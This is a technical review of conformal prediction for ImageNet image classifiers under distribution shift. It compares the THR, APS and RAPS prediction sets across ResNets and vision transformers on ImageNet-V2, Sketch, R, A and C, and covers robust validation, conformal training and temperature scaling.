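In one of the earliest conformal experiments on a shifted version of ImageNet, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2020) recalibrated RAPS on 5,000 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images. RAPS then covered 90.0% of ImageNet-V2 images, with no loss of coverage. Because of the recalibration, this result isn't evidence that prediction sets calibrated on the original ImageNet maintain coverage under a shift.

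### Training on one dataset and calibrating on another

The images a classifier receives can differ from those it was trained on (a training shift) or from those used to set the threshold (a calibration shift). Only a calibration shift threatens the coverage guarantee. The experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues had a training shift but no calibration shift.

The coverage guarantee holds however the classifier was trained, as long as the calibration and test images come from the same source. Here both came from ImageNet-V2, so even a network with random weights would reach 90% coverage, though its prediction sets would be very large.

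A shift between the training and calibration data makes the sets larger. The RAPS sets averaged 2.11 labels on ordinary ImageNet and 5.69 on ImageNet-V2, so maintaining 90% coverage took about 2.7 times as many labels per image. A less certain classifier can produce larger sets even with the old threshold, and recalibration loosens the threshold to recover true labels that would otherwise be missed. The two averages don't separate these effects.

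Recalibrating also requires labelled images, but relatively few. By the Beta formula from the first section, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.4 points with 5,000 calibration images, 1.3 points with 500 (one for every two classes), and 3 points with 100. A user who can label a few hundred of the new images can close most of a large coverage gap, although the resulting sets may be too big to be useful.

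Later papers kept this protocol. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) set aside 3,000 ImageNet-V2 images to calibrate its predictors for that test set. Such results fairly compare set sizes on harder images, but they are not evidence of how a threshold calibrated on ordinary ImageNet would perform on those images.

### A threshold for the worst nearby distribution

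Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, considered a user who has no labelled images from the new source. They assumed a limit on how far the distribution of true-label scores can move, then chose a threshold that keeps 90% coverage under the worst distribution within that limit.

They use an f-divergence to measure how far the distribution of scores moves. Let P₀ be the distribution of true-label scores on the calibration data and P a possible new one. For each score value, let r be its probability (or density) under P divided by that under P₀. The divergence is the average of f(r) under P₀, where f is a convex function that is zero at r = 1. Their experiments use the chi-squared divergence, with f(r) = (r − 1)², which is zero if the distribution hasn't changed and grows as the ratios move away from 1. All distributions with a divergence of at most ρ form a ball of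 radius ρ around P₀.

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one is simple because coverage depends only on how much probability lies at or below the threshold. Suppose that share is β on the old data and a shift lowers it to z. The smallest divergence that can do this comes from shrinking every probability below the threshold by the same factor, z/β, and enlarging every probability above it by (1 − z)/(1 − β). That divergence is

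β(z/β − 1)² + (1 − β)((1 − z)/(1 − β) − 1)² = (β − z)² / (β(1 − β)).

Setting it equal to ρ gives the lowest coverage that any distribution in the ball can produce (or zero, if the formula goes negative):

z = β − √(ρβ(1 − β)).

The paper has 2ρ under the root for this choice of f. The extra 2 comes from defining the chi-squared divergence with f(r) = ½(r − 1)², as the paper does a few lines earlier.

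To guarantee 90% coverage, the user sets z = 0.9 and solves for β. With ρ = 0.01, β is about 0.926, so the threshold must cover 92.6% of the calibration images. The robust method is therefore ordinary split conformal prediction with a target above 90%, plus a finite-sample correction that is negligible at ImageNet's scale.

The guaranteed coverage falls gradually if the shift is larger than the user assumed. By the same formula, a threshold set for ρ = 0.01 still guarantees about 84% coverage when the true divergence is 0.11, compared with 80% for an ordinary 90% threshold.

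Since no calibration set can reveal how far future images will move, the choice of ρ is a guess. Cauchois and colleagues base it on variation within the data they already have. If some large group of calibration images has poor coverage, a future dataset might consist mostly of such images. They look for the half-space (all the images on one side of a plane in feature space) with the lowest coverage, ignoring any that hold less than a minimum share of the images. They then raise the threshold until coverage there reaches 90%. They tried three ways of choosing which direction the plane faces:

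- Sampling: draw many random directions and require 90% coverage in the worst half-space for most of them.
- Regression: fit a linear model that predicts the true-label score from the features, and use the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest.
- Classification: train a linear classifier to separate the half of the images with the highest scores from the rest, and use the direction that separates them.

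The search produces a threshold, which is then converted into a radius, ρ. If no two calibration scores are equal, each threshold corresponds to exactly one radius, so ρ is the chosen threshold expressed as a divergence. The conversion broadens the guarantee to cover any shift within the divergence ball of radius ρ, not only shifts towards the regions in the search.

The method is also limited because it searches for a threshold using only ordinary images, so a user would get the same threshold whether the next batch contained photographs from Flickr or pencil sketches. A threshold just loose enough for the sketches would probably be much too loose for the photographs.

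The radius ρ is only a rough guide to coverage, even when the shift is known. In a separate test on nine small regression datasets with a 95% target, Cauchois and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.01 and reweighted the test data to create shifts. On five datasets, average coverage stayed above the target even though the measured divergence exceeded ρ. It was 0.02 to 0.05 on four of them and 3.65 on the fifth. Either the scores shifted less than the data as a whole, or these shifts were much less harmful to coverage than the worst shifts of the same size.

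### Coverage on re-collected photographs

For the ImageNet experiment, Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of the original dataset, calibrated on the other 30% with a 90% coverage target, and repeated this over 20 random splits. Their score was −log p(y), where p(y) is the softmax output for label y. It ranks labels in the same order as 1 − p(y), so it gives the same prediction sets as THR. Unlike most later coverage studies, they tested on Threshold0.7, one of the easier versions of ImageNet-V2.

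Without any correction, coverage on ImageNet-V2 was 80% against a target of 90%. The test used 10,000 images, so sampling noise can't explain the gap. On a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, coverage was 88% against a target of 95%. In both cases, the sets missed the correct label about twice as often as intended, or more.

The ImageNet coverage gap is still oddly large. Recht and colleagues had found that average accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on Threshold0.7. Cauchois and colleagues cite an accuracy drop of more than 11%, but that figure is for MatchedFrequency, the harder version. Coverage can fall further than accuracy, so the result is possible. However, Cauchois and colleagues calibrated on a random 30% of the original dataset, probably mostly from its large training portion. Any difference between that portion and the official validation images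 would add to the gap. They also describe the test set as having 200 classes, whereas Recht and colleagues built it with 1,000. This may be a mistake, but if they did score a subset, the label space would differ too. The experiment is good evidence that re-collecting photographs can noticeably reduce coverage, but it is a poor estimate of the loss for a threshold calibrated on the official validation images.

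All three versions of the robust method raised coverage. Their similar results are mildly reassuring, because each version relies on different assumptions about the shift, and none is likely to match how the new photographs were collected. Cauchois and colleagues describe the corrected sets as "not substantially larger" than the uncorrected ones, which they find somewhat surprising with so many classes.

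This result does not contradict the jump from 2.11 to 5.69 labels in the RAPS experiment. Cauchois and colleagues compared two thresholds on the same images, while the RAPS experiment compared two sets of images, each with its own threshold. So only the RAPS increase includes any growth that comes from the classifier being less certain about the new photographs. The two experiments also used different score functions and versions of ImageNet-V2.

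### Coverage on sketches

The largest drops in coverage in these early studies are on ImageNet-Sketch. Yilmaz and Heckel used two convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They set the thresholds for 90% coverage on ordinary validation images and applied them unchanged to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. The results served as a baseline for their main purpose, which was to test a correction that needs only unlabelled images. They chart uncorrected coverage on all three test sets but give figures only for ImageNet-Sketch, where it was 64% with APS and 38% with both THR and RAPS. They don't say which network these figures are for.

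The prediction sets were meant to contain the true label for 90% of images, but APS missed it on 36% of sketches, and THR and RAPS each missed it on 62%.

The table uses the formula from *Robust Validation* to put these results on one scale. It gives the smallest chi-squared divergence that could produce each loss of coverage, and the coverage a user would need on ordinary images to still reach the target under every shift of that size.

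| Measurement | Coverage after shift | Smallest possible ρ | Coverage needed on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold0.7, THR-equivalent score (Cauchois and colleagues) | 80% | 0.11 | 96.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, APS (Yilmaz and Heckel) | 64% | 0.75 | 98.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, THR or RAPS (Yilmaz and Heckel) | 38% | 3.0 | 99.7% |

The true divergences may be larger than these minimums, but a shift that isn't the worst of its size would need less protection. The last column still shows why planning for the worst case leads to large prediction sets. In Kasa and Taylor's tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 with a 99% target averaged 32.2 labels per set on unshifted images, so someone who prepared for sketches would get sets of roughly that size even on clean photographs.

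Yilmaz and Heckel object to worst-case methods because they give more coverage than necessary, and larger sets, whenever the actual shift is mild. They also say that Cauchois and colleagues consider covariate shifts, in which the images change but the relationship between image and label stays the same. That is true of the search for ρ, but the guarantee holds for any change in images or labels that stays within the ball. The objection to excess coverage and larger sets applies in either case.

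Coverage can also fall steeply when the new images are ordinary photographs. Yilmaz and Heckel ran another test on Living-17, which groups ImageNet's animal classes into 17 broader ones. A ResNet-18 learned the class "domestic cat" from tiger cats and Egyptian cats, and the shifted test set contained Persian and Siamese cats instead. APS coverage fell from 90% to 68%. The training and calibration data both lacked the new breeds, but only the calibration mismatch invalidated the coverage guarantee. Recalibrating on Persian and Siamese cats would have restored 90% coverage without retraining the network, but the prediction sets would have been larger.

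The 22-point loss is close to the 26 points that APS lost on sketches, but the models and label spaces differ too much for a direct comparison. A random guess is right about 6% of the time with 17 labels and 0.1% of the time with 1,000.

### Whether smaller sets lose more coverage

Yilmaz and Heckel inferred a general rule from the contrast between APS and the other two scores, which is that predictors with smaller sets tend to lose more coverage under a shift. If this is right, THR and RAPS, whose small sets make them attractive on ordinary images, will tend to lose more coverage than APS on shifted images.

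A plausible explanation is that THR and RAPS limit set size once the threshold is fixed, while APS effectively doesn't. If THR's softmax cutoff is c, a set can hold at most 1/c labels, because the softmax outputs sum to 1. With a RAPS threshold of q, no label ranked below k_reg + q/λ can enter, because its penalty alone would exceed the threshold. APS keeps adding labels until their total probability reaches the threshold, however many that takes.

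A classifier that cannot distinguish between 1,000 labels at all gives each one a softmax output of 0.001. With the invented settings from the four-class example (a THR cutoff of 0.20, an APS threshold of 0.96, and a RAPS threshold of 1.00 with λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2), APS returns 960 labels, RAPS returns 11 and THR returns none. APS keeps its coverage here by returning nearly every label. Real sketches rarely flatten the outputs this much, but the methods differ in the same way whenever the true label falls in the ranking and the probabilities spread out.

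APS has an advantage only if the classifier becomes uncertain. If the classifier assigns probability 0.99 to a wrong label, THR and APS with these settings both miss the true label, and RAPS includes it only if it ranks second.

Larger sets don't necessarily keep their coverage under shift. Adding ten labels that are never correct to every THR set would enlarge the sets without raising coverage. A random score that ignores the image returns about 900 of the 1,000 labels and keeps 90% coverage under any shift. Extra labels help only if they include true labels of the shifted images that the smaller sets miss. The link between set size and coverage is therefore better understood as a tendency among these scores than as a general law.

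The evidence for it in 2022 was narrow. The quoted ImageNet figures cover one kind of shift, and the ImageNet experiments used two networks, both convolutional. Sampling noise is small, with a standard error of only about 0.2 points on 50,000 sketches. The comparison between APS and RAPS is also fairly well controlled, because the two scores differ only in the rank penalty. But the RAPS figure is for one choice of that penalty. As λ shrinks to zero, RAPS becomes APS, so a milder penalty should bring RAPS's coverage closer to the 64% for APS.

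The figures don't fully rank the three scores, because THR and RAPS both had 38% coverage. Yilmaz and Heckel note that THR usually gives slightly smaller sets than RAPS, so by their rule it should lose slightly more coverage. Kasa and Taylor's ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-A go in the expected direction, with much higher coverage for APS than for THR, but they add little support for the rule because the filter that created ImageNet-A disadvantages THR in particular.

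## The 2023 comparison of score functions and architectures

At a 2023 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, Kasa and Taylor presented a much broader comparison than Yilmaz and Heckel's. They tested three score functions on six networks, four of them transformers, and applied the same thresholds to eight kinds of altered or re-collected images.

### Six networks from three families

ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are convolutional networks. ViT-S and ViT-B (small and base) are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. Both ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a far larger dataset, and then trained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. DeiT-S and DeiT-B are also transformers, but they were trained on the 1,000-class data alone, with what Kasa and Taylor call "a carefully designed training procedure". This comparison therefore can't show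 how much of a difference between a ViT and a ResNet comes from the architecture, the extra data or the training method.

Kasa and Taylor set each threshold for 90% coverage by the protocol already described, using ten random halves of the ImageNet validation images. On the remaining halves, all 18 combinations of network and score covered between 89.8% and 90.0% of images. The RAPS penalty was milder for the ResNets (λ = 0.01, starting at the sixth label) than for the transformers, so RAPS results for the two kinds of network are not directly comparable.

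### Results on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

The first table gives coverage in percent, in the order THR / APS / RAPS.

| Network | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 / 86.3 / 76.6 | 50.4 / 71.0 / 48.9 | 2.9 / 20.3 / 2.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 / 86.1 / 78.2 | 53.4 / 72.3 / 52.8 | 17.6 / 40.2 / 16.5 |
| DeiT-S | 81.1 / 90.1 / 84.0 | 50.8 / 85.1 / 58.8 | 39.6 / 82.8 / 51.9 |
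| DeiT-B | 81.3 / 87.7 / 83.8 | 55.4 / 80.9 / 62.6 | 46.9 / 74.5 / 59.1 |
| ViT-S | 80.7 / 87.2 / 83.1 | 51.6 / 77.7 / 59.2 | 37.5 / 67.3 / 47.8 |
| ViT-B | 80.5 / 87.7 / 84.3 | 58.1 / 83.6 / 67.9 | 48.6 / 80.3 / 63.6 |

The second gives the average number of labels per set, in the same order.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.05 / 9.06 / 3.78 | 2.46 / 15.80 / 2.25 | 3.37 / 26.55 / 3.49 | 3.08 / 16.13 / 3.08 |
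| ResNet-152 | 1.79 / 6.37 / 2.98 | 2.08 / 11.60 / 2.01 | 2.74 / 22.72 / 3.14 | 3.08 / 15.86 / 3.05 |
| DeiT-S | 1.42 / 90.53 / 2.09 | 1.61 / 133.04 / 2.64 | 1.39 / 73.53 / 5.25 | 2.25 / 69.38 / 5.19 |
| DeiT-B | 1.24 / 11.59 / 1.59 | 1.34 / 18.15 / 1.89 | 1.01 / 43.12 / 3.66 | 1.41 / 30.66 / 3.27 |
| ViT-S | 1.37 / 4.53 / 1.72 | 1.48 / 8.17 / 2.09 | 1.32 / 26.30 / 3.59 | 1.75 / 13.95 / 3.29 |
| ViT-B | 1.19 / 4.64 / 1.54 | 1.22 / 9.10 / 1.89 | 0.95 / 27.47 / 3.20 | 1.20 / 16.39 / 3.13 |

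The ResNet RAPS figures have problems, described below, and nothing in this section relies on them.

On ImageNet-V2, THR coverage is almost the same for all six networks, between 80.5% and 81.5%. The sets miss the true label on about 19% of images, nearly twice the permitted rate. APS coverage is higher, at 86.1% to 90.1%. Only DeiT-S reaches the target, and its APS sets average 133 labels, too many to be much use for identifying what is in a photograph.

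For the transformers, RAPS is a reasonable compromise. On ImageNet-V2, its coverage is 2 to 4 points higher than that of THR, and its sets contain between half a label and one label more per image. The coverage advantage grows to 7 to 10 points on ImageNet-R and 10 to 15 on ImageNet-A, though RAPS still falls far short of 90% on both.

Yilmaz and Heckel found that smaller sets tend to lose more coverage, and these results extend that finding to transformers. For all four transformers, on every shifted test set in the comparison, THR has the smallest sets and the lowest coverage, RAPS is in the middle, and APS has the largest sets and the highest coverage. The tendency doesn't hold when comparing one network with another. With THR on ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50's sets are twice as large as ViT-B's (2.46 labels against 1.22), but both networks have about 81% coverage.

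### Coverage as a corruption gets worse

Kasa and Taylor also broke down ImageNet-C coverage by severity for THR and RAPS, but not for APS. The table gives THR coverage for every network. For the transformers, it also gives RAPS coverage after the slash.

| Corruption and network | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contrast** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 62.7 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
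| ResNet-152 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 65.7 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| DeiT-S | 86.7 / 88.7 | 85.9 / 88.0 | 84.0 / 87.0 | 77.8 / 83.5 | 63.3 / 73.5 |
| DeiT-B | 85.3 / 93.0 | 84.5 / 92.7 | 82.5 / 91.9 | 75.0 / 88.7 | 55.1 / 79.7 |
| ViT-S | 84.4 / 86.9 | 82.0 / 85.6 | 76.1 / 82.8 | 54.2 / 69.7 | 16.3 / 34.9 |
| ViT-B | 85.3 / 88.0 | 83.8 / 87.4 | 80.1 / 86.2 | 63.7 / 80.4 | 28.0 / 55.1 |
| **Brightness** | | | | | |
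| ResNet-50 | 87.1 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 80.9 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 82.6 | 78.0 |
| DeiT-S | 88.1 / 89.3 | 87.6 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 88.7 | 85.1 / 87.9 | 82.5 / 86.5 |
| DeiT-B | 88.0 / 89.4 | 87.8 / 89.3 | 86.8 / 89.2 | 85.4 / 88.7 | 83.4 / 87.4 |
| ViT-S | 87.7 / 88.6 | 87.1 / 88.2 | 85.9 / 87.4 | 83.8 / 86.1 | 80.5 / 84.1 |
| ViT-B | 87.7 / 88.8 | 87.2 / 88.6 | 86.3 / 88.1 | 84.6 / 87.4 | 82.2 / 86.2 |
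| **Motion blur** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 53.3 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 46.0 | 34.0 |
| DeiT-S | 85.2 / 88.2 | 80.2 / 85.3 | 69.8 / 78.3 | 54.0 / 65.6 | 42.9 / 55.9 |
| DeiT-B | 85.1 / 87.3 | 81.4 / 85.1 | 73.9 / 80.1 | 61.2 / 70.9 | 51.3 / 63.0 |
| ViT-S | 84.5 / 86.8 | 80.3 / 84.3 | 71.6 / 78.5 | 58.2 / 68.8 | 48.8 / 61.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.2 / 88.1 | 81.9 / 86.4 | 74.7 / 82.4 | 63.2 / 75.2 | 54.2 / 68.4 |

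Networks with similar coverage on ImageNet-V2 differ widely under contrast corruption. At severity 5, THR covers 7.3% of images with ResNet-50, 28.0% with ViT-B and 55.1% with DeiT-B. The smaller DeiT-S does better than DeiT-B at every contrast severity when both use THR, although Kasa and Taylor conclude that the larger transformers degrade least overall.

Averages over severity hide large differences between severity levels. ResNet-50's THR coverage on contrast averages 51%, but it drops from 63% at severity 3 to 30% at severity 4. Brightness reduces coverage far less, and the worst network still covers 75.6% at severity 5. Averaged over the six networks, THR coverage is nearly the same on contrast (65.1%), motion blur (65.2%) and Gaussian noise (65.8%), so there is little evidence for Kasa and Taylor's description of motion blur as the most damaging of their four corruptions.

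In the 2023 comparison, the coverage of RAPS with ViT-B or DeiT-B stays within a few points of the target up to severity 3 on most corruptions. Motion blur is the exception, with coverage of 82.4% and 80.1%. On mild contrast changes, RAPS with DeiT-B covers 93.0%, which is above the target.

For APS there are only averages over the five severities. The table gives coverage in percent, with the average set size in brackets.

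| Network | Contrast | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.8 (178) | 90.2 (28) | 81.5 (115) | 86.4 (118) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.4 (138) | 90.4 (21) | 83.9 (85) | 87.3 (81) |
| DeiT-S | 92.7 (144) | 91.7 (132) | 94.0 (236) | 93.3 (253) |
| DeiT-B | 98.4 (216) | 91.5 (23) | 94.5 (84) | 89.7 (43) |
| ViT-S | 89.9 (90) | 89.5 (8) | 88.7 (41) | 88.4 (31) |
| ViT-B | 91.3 (83) | 89.9 (8) | 91.2 (34) | 89.4 (27) |

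Under the contrast shift, ResNet-50's prediction sets reach 87.8% coverage with APS and 51.2% with THR, using the same softmax outputs. The APS sets average 178 labels per image, compared with 2.66 for THR. Under the brightness shift, APS with the ViTs stays within one percentage point of the target coverage with about eight labels per image.

*Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured THR with ResNet-50 again and got the same coverage, to within rounding, on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The corruption results changed more, with coverage of 36% instead of 30% for contrast at severity 4, and 7% instead of 11.5% for Gaussian noise at severity 5. Sampling error is far too small to explain these changes, so something else must have changed, perhaps the image preprocessing or the network weights. Since Kasa and Taylor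 worked on both papers, an independent replication might differ by more. The large differences in the severity table are reliable, but differences of a few points between two networks may not be.

### Unreliable RAPS figures for the ResNets

On ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50's average RAPS set shrinks from 3.78 labels to 2.25, and ResNet-152's from 2.98 to 2.01. Both networks are less accurate on these images, and their THR and APS sets grow. RAPS and APS give identical scores to the first five labels under the ResNet settings, so it is hard to see how the same outputs could enlarge the APS sets by 75% and shrink the RAPS sets by 40%.

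For Gaussian noise, the RAPS results by severity do not match the summary table of Kasa and Taylor. ResNet-50's five severity values average 64.0%, but the summary table lists 48.7%. For ResNet-152, the figures are 70.6% and 57.6%. The THR values agree to within about half a point. The severity values are also odd because ResNet-50 with RAPS reportedly covers more images under mild noise (84.5%) than under mild brightening (83.2%), whereas with THR it covers 77.9% under mild noise and 87.1% under mild brightening.

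One possible explanation is that the paper mixes results from two RAPS penalties, but nothing in it confirms this. Whatever the cause, the figures can't show whether RAPS does better or worse than THR on a ResNet.

The paper also has two less important errors. The severity table labels its noise column "Gaussian Blur", although the column's THR averages match the summary for Gaussian noise. ViT-S's five THR values for brightness average 85.0%, but the summary gives 86.9%.

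### What accuracy buys

Kasa and Taylor plotted coverage against accuracy and found that more accurate networks generally had higher coverage under shift. With RAPS, the relationship was close to linear. With THR, coverage improved less, and extra accuracy mostly made the sets smaller.

The reason is calibration, which brings every network to the same 90% coverage on ordinary images. ViT-B's top label is correct on 84.6% of them, so its sets need to add only 5.4 points of coverage and its THR cutoff can be strict. ResNet-50's top label is correct on 76.1%, so its sets need to add 13.8 points, which requires a looser cutoff.

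| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, ImageNet-V2 | THR coverage minus accuracy, ordinary | THR coverage minus accuracy, ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.2 | 13.8 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 67.0 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| DeiT-S | 81.3 | 70.7 | 8.7 | 10.4 |
| DeiT-B | 83.8 | 73.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| ViT-S | 81.3 | 70.3 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B | 84.6 | 74.0 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

On ImageNet-V2, accuracy falls by 13.0 points for ResNet-50 and 10.6 points for ViT-B. ResNet-50's looser cutoff offsets four points of this loss and ViT-B's offsets about one, so coverage for both models is nine to ten points below the target. ViT-B's sets are half the size of ResNet-50's and miss the true label about as often.

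On larger shifts, the networks differ more in accuracy, and coverage rises with accuracy to some extent. From ResNet-50 to ViT-B, accuracy on ImageNet-R rises from 36.2% to 56.8%, while THR coverage rises only from 50.4% to 58.1%. Some less accurate networks have higher coverage, such as ResNet-152, which is less accurate than DeiT-S on ImageNet-R (41.3% against 46.0%) but covers more with THR (53.4% against 50.8%). Because the six networks come from three families, the plots mix the effect of accuracy with the effects of other differences between the families. Comparing networks of equal accuracy is a fairer test.

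ImageNet-W adds a translucent watermark to the ordinary ImageNet validation images, because earlier work had found that vision models use watermarks as a shortcut. The accuracy of both ResNets fell to about 49%, so the extra depth of ResNet-152 did not help. The four transformers were 74% to 79% accurate, and with APS their prediction sets contained the correct label for 90% to 91% of the images.

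ResNet-50 with APS covered only 73.4% of the watermarked images, compared with an average of 87.8% under contrast changes, even though its accuracy was higher with the watermark (48.7% against 35.7%). Its APS sets averaged 12.8 labels with the watermark and 178 under contrast changes. This is probably because low contrast reduces ResNet-50's confidence, which APS can compensate for with larger sets, while a watermark leads to wrong predictions made with some confidence.

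### Training a network to produce small sets

The experiments described so far apply the conformal step after training. Kasa and Taylor also tried conformal training (ConfTr), an earlier method that includes this step in training. ConfTr splits each batch of training images in two, sets a threshold τ on one part, forms prediction sets on the other, and penalises the network for large sets.

Whether a label is in a set is a yes-or-no matter, which gives gradient descent nothing to work with. ConfTr therefore replaces it with a soft membership between 0 and 1, a logistic function of (s − τ)/T. Here s is the label's softmax output and T is a constant that controls how sharp the transition is. The penalty on size is

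max(0, sum of soft memberships over all labels − κ),

where κ = 1 lets the network include one label free of charge. A second term penalises sets that leave out the true label. The threshold used during training is only approximate, so ordinary calibration still follows at the end.

The two versions of ResNet-50 from the first section, one trained with the usual loss and one with ConfTr, both started from a network already trained on ImageNet, with its final layer reset. The coverage target was 99%. On ImageNet-V2 both versions covered 97%, so they missed the true label about three times as often as intended. ConfTr's sets were a little smaller (47.0 labels against 50.8), as they had been on ordinary images, and its accuracy was four points lower. Compared with ordinary images, the two versions' sets grew by 57% and 58%.

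This is unsurprising, since the loss rewards small sets on training images and has no term for shifted ones. However, the experiment is a weak test because it covers only one network and one mild shift. Rounding to whole percentages could also hide a difference of nearly a point, which is large when coverage falls by only about two points.

### Sets that shrink under shift

One of Kasa and Taylor's main findings is that prediction sets grow under shift, which they treat as a sign that the network has become less certain. Their tables mostly show this growth for APS, and for RAPS on the transformers. The one exception is that APS sets for DeiT-S shrink on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where there are probably only 200 labels to choose from.

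THR differs in that its sets can shrink under shift. On the contrast corruption, where all 1,000 labels are available, ViT-B's average set shrinks from 1.19 labels to 1.04 while its coverage falls from 90.0% to 68.2%. DeiT-B's sets shrink from 1.24 to 1.13 and ViT-S's from 1.37 to 1.25. On ImageNet-R, the THR sets of all four transformers are smaller than on ordinary photographs, although the shorter list of labels there may contribute. ViT-B's sets there average 0.95 labels, so at least 5% of them must be empty.

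A small THR set doesn't necessarily mean an image is easy, because both very confident and very flat softmax outputs produce small sets. On the contrast-shifted images, ViT-B's APS sets grew from 4.6 labels to 83, so its outputs probably became flatter. On the same images, its average THR set shrank even though the miss rate tripled. Counting the empty sets separately would give a better warning than monitoring average set size.

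In later work with colleagues, Kasa took a less favourable view of set size as a warning. They found that ordinary THR sets hardly change in size even when coverage changes, and called this undesirable in a method meant to convey uncertainty. In one of their tests, corruption severity moved gradually between 1 and 5 over a stream of images. THR sets averaged 3.1 labels and included the correct label for 59% of the images. In the worst run of 128 images, coverage was off target by 70 percentage points, yet the largest average set size in any such run was 3.6 labels.

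### Why APS sets range from 4 labels to 90

DeiT-S and ViT-S both classify 81.3% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. Their prediction sets are about the same size with THR (1.42 labels for DeiT-S and 1.37 for ViT-S) and with RAPS (2.09 and 1.72), but with APS they average 90.5 labels for DeiT-S and 4.5 for ViT-S.

The two networks must therefore differ mainly in the tail of tiny softmax outputs. For example, two hypothetical classifiers might both give 0.80 to the top label and 0.10 to the second, but one divides the remaining 0.10 equally among eight labels and the other among all 998. A THR cutoff of 0.05 gives both classifiers sets of two labels. With an APS threshold of 0.95, the first classifier's set has six labels and the second's has 501. Raising the APS threshold by 0.01 adds another 100 labels to the second set.

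In *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, Huang, Xi and colleagues (2023) tested how much these tail values enlarge APS sets. They replaced every softmax output with the same constant, so that only the ranking of the labels mattered, and recalibrated. With the Inception network on ordinary ImageNet, this reduced the average set from 88.18 labels to 6.33 at the same coverage. ResNeXt-101 had larger APS sets than ResNet-152 despite being more accurate, but when only the rankings were used, more accurate networks had smaller sets.

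They proved why. Let A(r) be the share of images whose true label is among the top r, and let k be the smallest number for which A(k) reaches 90%. With a large calibration set, the average size of a ranking-only set is

k − 1 + (0.9 − A(k − 1)) / (A(k) − A(k − 1)).

If the true label is in the top three for 88% of images and in the top four for 91%, then k = 4 and the average is 3.67 labels. The drawback is that every image gets three or four labels, however easy or hard it is to classify, so the sets can't grow under a shift.

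The length of the tail depends partly on the softmax temperature, a number T that divides the network's raw outputs before the softmax converts them to probabilities. A value above 1 evens out the probabilities and a value below 1 sharpens them, while the ranking and the accuracy stay the same. Because many networks are overconfident, researchers often choose a T slightly above 1 so that the top probability matches the actual accuracy. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found that this adjustment makes APS sets larger, even though the probabilities are more accurate.

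Their explanation starts with a theorem that, for any image and any L below the number of labels, raising the temperature T above 1 lowers the combined probability of the top L labels, unless all labels were equally probable. This follows because temperature changes the ratio between two probabilities from p/q to (p/q)^(1/T), which is closer to 1, so every label in the top L becomes less probable relative to every label outside it. The APS score is a running total of the top labels' probabilities, so all the scores fall, and so does the calibrated threshold.

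A lower threshold shrinks the sets, while lower scores enlarge them, so the theorem alone doesn't determine whether sets grow. That depends on which falls further. The threshold comes from fairly hard images, whose probabilities were already spread out and change less. On a typical image, one label dominates, and its probability can fall further.

The four-class example from the first section shows the effect. Suppose the image with outputs of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 is a mink, the third label, and its score sets the APS threshold at 0.95. An easier image has outputs of 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005, so its set contains one label. At T = 2, the mink's score falls to 0.88, and so does the threshold. The easier image's running totals become 0.73, 0.86, 0.95 and 1, so its set contains two labels. With 1,000 classes, the same process can add dozens of labels to a set.

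Two other groups measured the effect on ImageNet. Fillioux and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1.1 for all 17 of their foundation models. In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead searched for the temperature that makes APS sets small. In the table, coverage is 90% before and after each change.

| Study | Network | New T | THR set size | APS set size | RAPS set size |
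|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabah and Tirer | ResNet-152 | 1.227 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| Fillioux and colleagues | DINOv2-B | 1.1 | 1.36 → 1.36 | 7.50 → 10.46 | 1.67 → 1.77 |
| Fillioux and colleagues | CLIP (ViT-B) | 1.1 | 3.03 → 3.01 | 9.50 → 11.11 | 3.73 → 3.53 |
| Xi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.705 | not given | 9.06 → 4.79 | 5.99 → 3.56 |
| Xi and colleagues | ViT-B | 0.517 | not given | 14.64 → 2.32 | 6.89 → 1.80 |

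After recalibration, APS sets grew for all 17 models tested by Fillioux and colleagues, while no THR average changed by more than 0.05 labels. THR sets barely change because recalibration moves the THR cutoff along with the probabilities, and THR never sums the small probabilities in the tail. Lowering the temperature shrinks APS sets, but Xi and colleagues found that below about 0.2 the smallest probabilities round to zero in the computer's arithmetic and the sets become large again. Dabah and Tirer found that a higher temperature spreads APS coverage more evenly over the classes, so making the sets smaller also makes their coverage less even.

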